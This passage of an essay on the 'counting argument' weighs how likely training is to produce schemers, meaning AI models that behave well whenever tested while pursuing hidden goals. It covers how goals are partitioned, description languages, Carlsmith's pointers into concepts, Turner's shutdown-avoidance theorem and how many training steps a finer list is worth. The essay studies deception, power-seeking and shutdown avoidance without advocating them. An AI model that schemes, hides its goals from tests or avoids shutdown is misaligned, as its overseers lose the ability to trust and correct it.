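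Huemer would object that we can't do without initial probabilities. The probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of the evidence. If neither of those has a value before we look at the evidence, he argues, no amount of evidence can give the hypothesis a probability. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to estimate the probability of scheming. But it is a reason to have some initial probabilities, not to make them equal for the goals on a particular list. Norton also allows equal probabilities, but only if we know enough to identify the right partition. For scheming, that would mean knowing something about how training leads to one goal instead of another.

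## Which conclusions hold at every level of detail

We wouldn't need to know the right way to divide goals if every sensible way gave nearly the same answer. This is arguably true of alignment, because an aligned goal has to meet certain requirements, and describing goals in more detail doesn't remove any of them.

### Counting requirements instead of goals

Suppose we describe each possible goal with a string of *n* bits, and a goal is aligned if *k* particular bits have the right values. The other *n* − *k* bits can take any value, so 2^(*n* − *k*) of the 2^*n* strings are aligned. The aligned share is 2^−*k*, which doesn't depend on *n*. If *k* is 10, one string in 1,024 is aligned, whether the strings have 10 bits, 30 or a billion.

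The extra bits might record whether a model prefers brass to steel. An aligned model can have either preference, just as a misaligned one can, so each extra bit doubles the number of both aligned and misaligned goals. The extra bits therefore cancel in the ratio of the two counts, like the idle bits in Hubinger's programs. Our earlier split of the paperclip goal into steel and brass did change the ratio, because it added a misaligned goal without adding an aligned one.

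We can treat scheming in the same way. Suppose a goal leads to scheming if three bits have the right values, one that makes the goal reach beyond the episode and two that make it ambitious enough for seeking power to be worthwhile. A non-schemer earns high reward only if the first bit has the opposite value and nine other bits have particular values. Schemers then have a share of 2^−3 and non-schemers 2^−10, which is 128 schemers for every non-schemer at any *n* of 10 or more. This is probably the best case for the counting argument, because it relies only on scheming having fewer requirements than honest good performance, and not on a long list of goals like paperclips and staples.

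That is still a substantial assumption. If scheming also requires a model to have no objection to deceiving people, and this takes one more bit, the ratio falls to 64 to 1. If it takes seven bits instead of one, schemers and non-schemers are equally common.

Non-schemers can also be more varied than ten fixed bits suggest. The essay *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes kludges, which combine several motives that together produce the behaviour training selects for. Suppose a model meets ten kinds of situation in training, and in each kind it could earn full reward by acting on any of three motives. Choosing one motive for each kind gives 3^10 = 59,049 kludges, and adding them to the earlier list of 100 goals lowers the schemers' share from 95% to about 0.2%. This makes it hard to claim that schemers outnumber non-schemers under every way of counting,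 but it doesn't show that schemers are rare, because we could give them mixed motives too.

### When the description is too coarse

The formula also fails if we describe goals in too little detail. Suppose ten bits matter for alignment but we record only seven of them, which gives 128 cells. In 127 of these cells, at least one recorded bit is wrong, so every goal in them is misaligned. The remaining cell contains all eight combinations of the three unrecorded bits, and only one of those is aligned. If we call this cell aligned, the aligned share is 1/128, which is eight times the true share. If we call it misaligned, the share is zero.

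Everyday descriptions of goals probably create many mixed cells like this. "Wants to be helpful" covers both models that would lie to users for the users' own good and models that wouldn't. To find out what fraction of such a cell is aligned, we have to look at the details the description leaves out.

The aligned share can change even when no cell mixes aligned and misaligned goals. Suppose we sort goals by how many of the ten bits are right. This gives 11 cells, and only the one with all ten bits right is aligned. If we give the cells equal weight, the aligned share is 1/11, or about 9%, which is 93 times as high as before.

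These are again Carnap's two ways of listing coin tosses. If every string is equally likely, the tenth bit has a 1/2 chance of being right even when the other nine are. If every number of right bits is equally likely, its chance is 10/11. The higher figure may well be closer to the truth for AI systems, because a model that has learned honesty, fairness and kindness from human writing has probably learned some patience too. The 2^−*k* argument therefore depends on the requirements being as unrelated as separate coin tosses, which nobody has shown.

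### How the language changes the number of requirements

The number of bits needed to specify an aligned goal also depends on the language used to describe goals. In a language with words only for atoms, describing what a group of developers want could take billions of bits. In a language with 1,024 equally long words for goals, one of which means "what the trainers intend", it takes ten. If that word has a two-bit code instead, the aligned share is 1/4. Adding more bits to every description doesn't change any of these figures, so the argument can give almost any answer even when splitting goals more finely doesn't affect it.

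Computer scientists often ignore the choice of language when they measure complexity. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant. Carlsmith isn't sure when such constants matter. They can matter here because *k* is a constant too, and a difference of ten bits changes the aligned share by a factor of 1,024. Someone predicting a long series of observations will eventually have enough data to outweigh a bad choice of language, but increasing *n* doesn't offset that choice.

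We also have to measure *k* without assuming the answer. Any probability can be written as 2^−*k* for some *k* (the 9% above is about 2^−3.5), so "alignment takes ten bits" could just be another way of saying that one goal in 1,024 is aligned. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity", and Belrose and Pope's warning about treating "simple" as another word for "likely" also applies here.

### Using the model's own concepts

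A trained model's own concepts might supply the language for measuring how complex a goal is. A model capable of scheming would already have concepts such as honesty and reward, and a schemer would need them as much as an aligned model would, to pass as one. Carlsmith therefore thinks we should count only the extra complexity of turning a concept the model already has into a goal.

Carlsmith imagines a model that stores its concepts in a numbered database and has a goal that points to one of them. If there are 2^50 concepts, a pointer never needs more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a typical non-schemer goal would take at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest schemer goal. Since a large model might have a trillion parameters, he suspects that schemers gain very little from having simpler goals.

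Fifty bits is a negligible amount of storage, but if each extra bit halved the chance that training would produce a goal, 50 extra bits would make that goal about 10^15 times less likely. The 2^−*k* argument relies on an assumption like this, which Carlsmith doesn't make. Anyone using the argument has to explain why a saving too small to affect the model's performance would have such a large effect on its goal.

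Weighting goals by the length of their pointers could at least make the level of detail matter less. Suppose the goal at location *i* in the database has a weight proportional to 1/*i*, so its weight roughly halves with each extra bit needed to write *i*. If only the goal at location 1 is aligned, its share of the total weight is about 10% in a database of 10,000 concepts and about 3% in a database of 2^50 concepts. With equal weights, its share would fall from one in 10,000 to about one in 10^15.

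A goal's location matters much more. Carlsmith imagines that the goal the trainers specified might be at location 12,634, with some schemer goals among the first 100. In the larger database, a goal at location 12,634 gets a share of about one in 445,000. The result now depends on the order of the concepts, as it depended before on the choice of language.

Concepts that come up constantly in training could be easier to turn into goals, but Carlsmith points out that this would help the specified goal and reward as well as any schemer goals connected with training. Without this effect, a strong preference for short pointers would have strange results. For example, if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up with that goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions.

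Looking at a model's own concepts is still more promising than choosing a language by intuition, because researchers can investigate those concepts. But researchers would have to decide when two patterns of activity represent the same concept, and the experiments on Gemma found several unrelated directions that predicted the same choices. They would also need evidence that concepts with short pointers become goals more often.

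### Do almost all ways of counting agree?

Someone could claim, without finding the correct language for describing goals, that the choice makes no difference because friendly goals are rare in nearly every language. One commenter told Davis in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay that most goals are misaligned on every measure that seems reasonable or that we can define reasonably well. The commenter expected much the same for more modest aims, such as getting a model to defer to people.

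The reader who objected to the 2026 essay with the Mercator map made a similar claim, except for ways of counting that have a lot of very specific information built in. The reader added that one sample space is the real one, even if we don't know which.

The essay had called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and the reply also applies to languages, because they need weights just as partitions do. A language with a short term for what the trainers intend may look contrived to us, because we have to add the term to our own. But someone who grew up with that language could find ours equally contrived for lacking the term, just as someone who grew up with "grue" could find "green" contrived.

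The reader replied with an example about AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a perfect reasoner. If we filled AIXI's goal slot with random bits, giving shorter strings more weight, the reader would bet 999,999 to 1 that the resulting agent's goal wouldn't be to make catgirls. Those odds correspond to a goal that takes about 20 bits to specify. The author answered that there is probably no single privileged way to encode goals, but accepted that some encodings look weirder than others and agreed with the gist of the reader's point.

 

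The conclusion about catgirls is hard to dispute, but the example shows less about friendliness. Any other goal that takes 20 bits to describe has the same odds, including each schemer's goal of that length. Friendly goals are rarer than the rest only if they all need long descriptions, which again depends on the description language.

The exception about building in specific information also matters a great deal, because developers build in such information when they train a model on human writing and reward it for following instructions. The author makes a similar point with a comparison to DNA, where legs are rare among the possibilities but not hard to select for. The comparison works less well for scheming, because selection can favor an animal whose legs let it outrun one without them, while a schemer and a saint may earn the same reward. The author didn't claim otherwise, and said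 that nobody really knows how hard it is to create a selection process that reliably leads to AI systems that don't kill us.

The two also disagreed about whether someone this uncertain needs a probability at all. The reader proposed a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does, and argued that anyone who takes it has an implied probability. That is true, but taking the bet shows only that they put the chance of survival above about one in 100 billion. The author was reluctant to bet at close to even odds and more willing as the odds became more lopsided. This seems a reasonable way to respond to partition dependence. The four-class table and its variants gave probabilities of a schemer from 4% to 95%, and all of them would justify a similar billion-dollar bet that a model isn't a schemer, but at even odds the right choice would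 depend on which list of classes was used.

### A theorem that holds for any starting probabilities

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a result that seems to avoid the need to choose a measure. Thorstad explains it with an agent that can either enter a room, where it can move between several states, or enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave. We assign any probabilities to the agent's reward functions, then consider every way of reassigning the rewards among the states. At least as many of these reassignments make the room more likely to be the best choice as make shutdown more likely. In this sense, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, whatever probabilities we started with.

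The result still depends on how we list the states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

A small example shows how the result reverses. Suppose an agent will settle permanently in whichever state has the highest reward, and it can choose between one shutdown state and two states in a room. If the three rewards are all different, shutdown is best in 1/3 of the ways to reassign them among the states. If we replace shutdown with ten dream states, a dream state is best in 10/12 of the reassignments, or about 83%.

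Someone could object that an intelligent agent would realise the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with this objection but thinks it undermines the original argument. If ten similar states can matter to the agent no more than one, we can't infer much from shutdown being only one state.

He also doubts that reassigning values tells us how an agent is likely to behave. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make him rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, helping her has the highest value in only a quarter of the reassignments. But listing more crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because he didn't get his values by drawing them at random. This argument is persuasive when applied to people with a normal upbringing, but for AI systems it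 depends on how well training teaches values, which people who worry about scheming are unsure about.

### Searching a large space

Even if aligned goals were rare on every list, training might find them easily. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares some predictions of AI doom to creationist arguments that put the odds of some biological feature arising at, say, one in 10^77. Such figures treat evolution as a single random draw, but natural selection keeps helpful mutations and builds on them. Things that work also tend to resemble other things that work. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% similar, so getting one from the other is much easier than assembling either from scratch.

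Someone guessing a 100-bit password all at once might need 2^100 attempts, but if they can check each bit separately, they need at most 100. The share of correct passwords is the same in both cases, so we can't work out how long the search will take from the share alone.

Gyges finds the same mistake in interpretations of the No Free Lunch theorems, which say that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Optimisation works in practice because the problems people want to solve aren't a random sample of all possible problems. The essay mainly argues against the claim that the space of possible minds is so vast that a superintelligent AI will almost certainly be hostile. Gyges accepts that AI systems could have goals very different from ours, but points out that developers start from human data and existing systems rather than drawing minds at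 random, and that each new system usually resembles earlier ones.

This answer works well against arguments based only on the size of a space, but less well against Carlsmith's counting argument, which already assumes that training has found models that earn high reward. A space can also have structure that leads towards bad outcomes. Gyges notes that saying capable minds tend to seek power is itself a claim about structure, and criticises those who make it for not looking for structure that could help. Gyges also expects small steps to be fairly safe as long as researchers understand the systems they already have. Understanding them could be difficult if one is a schemer that behaves well whenever researchers test it.

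### How many training steps a finer list is worth

In Carlsmith's invented example, training cancels a ratio of 2^100 in a hundred steps, each of which halves it. Splitting every schemer goal into a thousand raises the ratio to about 2^110, which takes ten more steps to cancel. Splitting each one into a trillion adds about 40 steps to the original hundred. Either increase is hardly noticeable in a run of a million steps.

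Grain matters little even if training is much less effective than this. If each step reduces the odds of a schemer by only 1%, cancelling the original ratio takes about 6,900 steps, and the thousandfold split adds about 690. But if each step reduces the odds by one part in a million, the split adds 6.9 million steps, which is more than the whole run. If steps don't change the odds at all, no amount of training makes up for the split.

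So the important question is whether training can distinguish schemers from non-schemers. Carlsmith compares a model that wants gold coins in the next ten minutes with one that wants them over all time. If training updates reflect only what happens within ten minutes, and both models collect the same number of coins in that time, the coin count won't make training favor either one.

The steps also have to provide new information. Training the CoinRun agent on a million more levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not have separated "get the coin" from "go right". Moving the coin in a few levels did much more to separate them. Similarly, Carlsmith suggests giving models opportunities to seek power, and penalising them for it, before they understand that they are in training. A model that wants power and doesn't know it is being trained will take the opportunity, and the resulting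 update will change the model. Once it understands the situation, it may behave well in the same test, which then no longer separates the two kinds of goal.

Training might still make schemers less likely because of the extra reasoning that Carlsmith expects them to need. If this reasoning lowers reward, or if training favors models that do less of it, every step could slightly reduce the odds of a schemer. But Carlsmith also considers the opposite possibility, that training starts with a reward-seeking model and gradually turns it into a schemer because schemers can have simpler goals. Each step could then slightly raise the odds of a schemer, and a few extra steps would cancel the effect of dividing non-schemer goals more finely.

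How finely goals are divided would matter little if training worked like drawing random weights until a network performs well, as experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest it sometimes roughly does. The probability of getting a schemer would then depend on how much of the parameter space occupied by well-performing networks belongs to schemers. Splitting a goal in two would also split its region in two, leaving the total unchanged. However, if one kind of network occupied a region 2^100 times as large as another's, extra training steps wouldn't offset the difference, because in this case the order and number of steps don't affect which kind training finds.

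Carlsmith guesses that the path training takes matters. He thinks schemers are most likely to arise if training comes across a suitable goal early and then gets stuck, because no small change to the model would increase its reward. The remaining hundreds of thousands of steps would then do little to reduce the odds of a schemer, and the outcome would depend on which goals training could reach when the model first understood that it was being trained.
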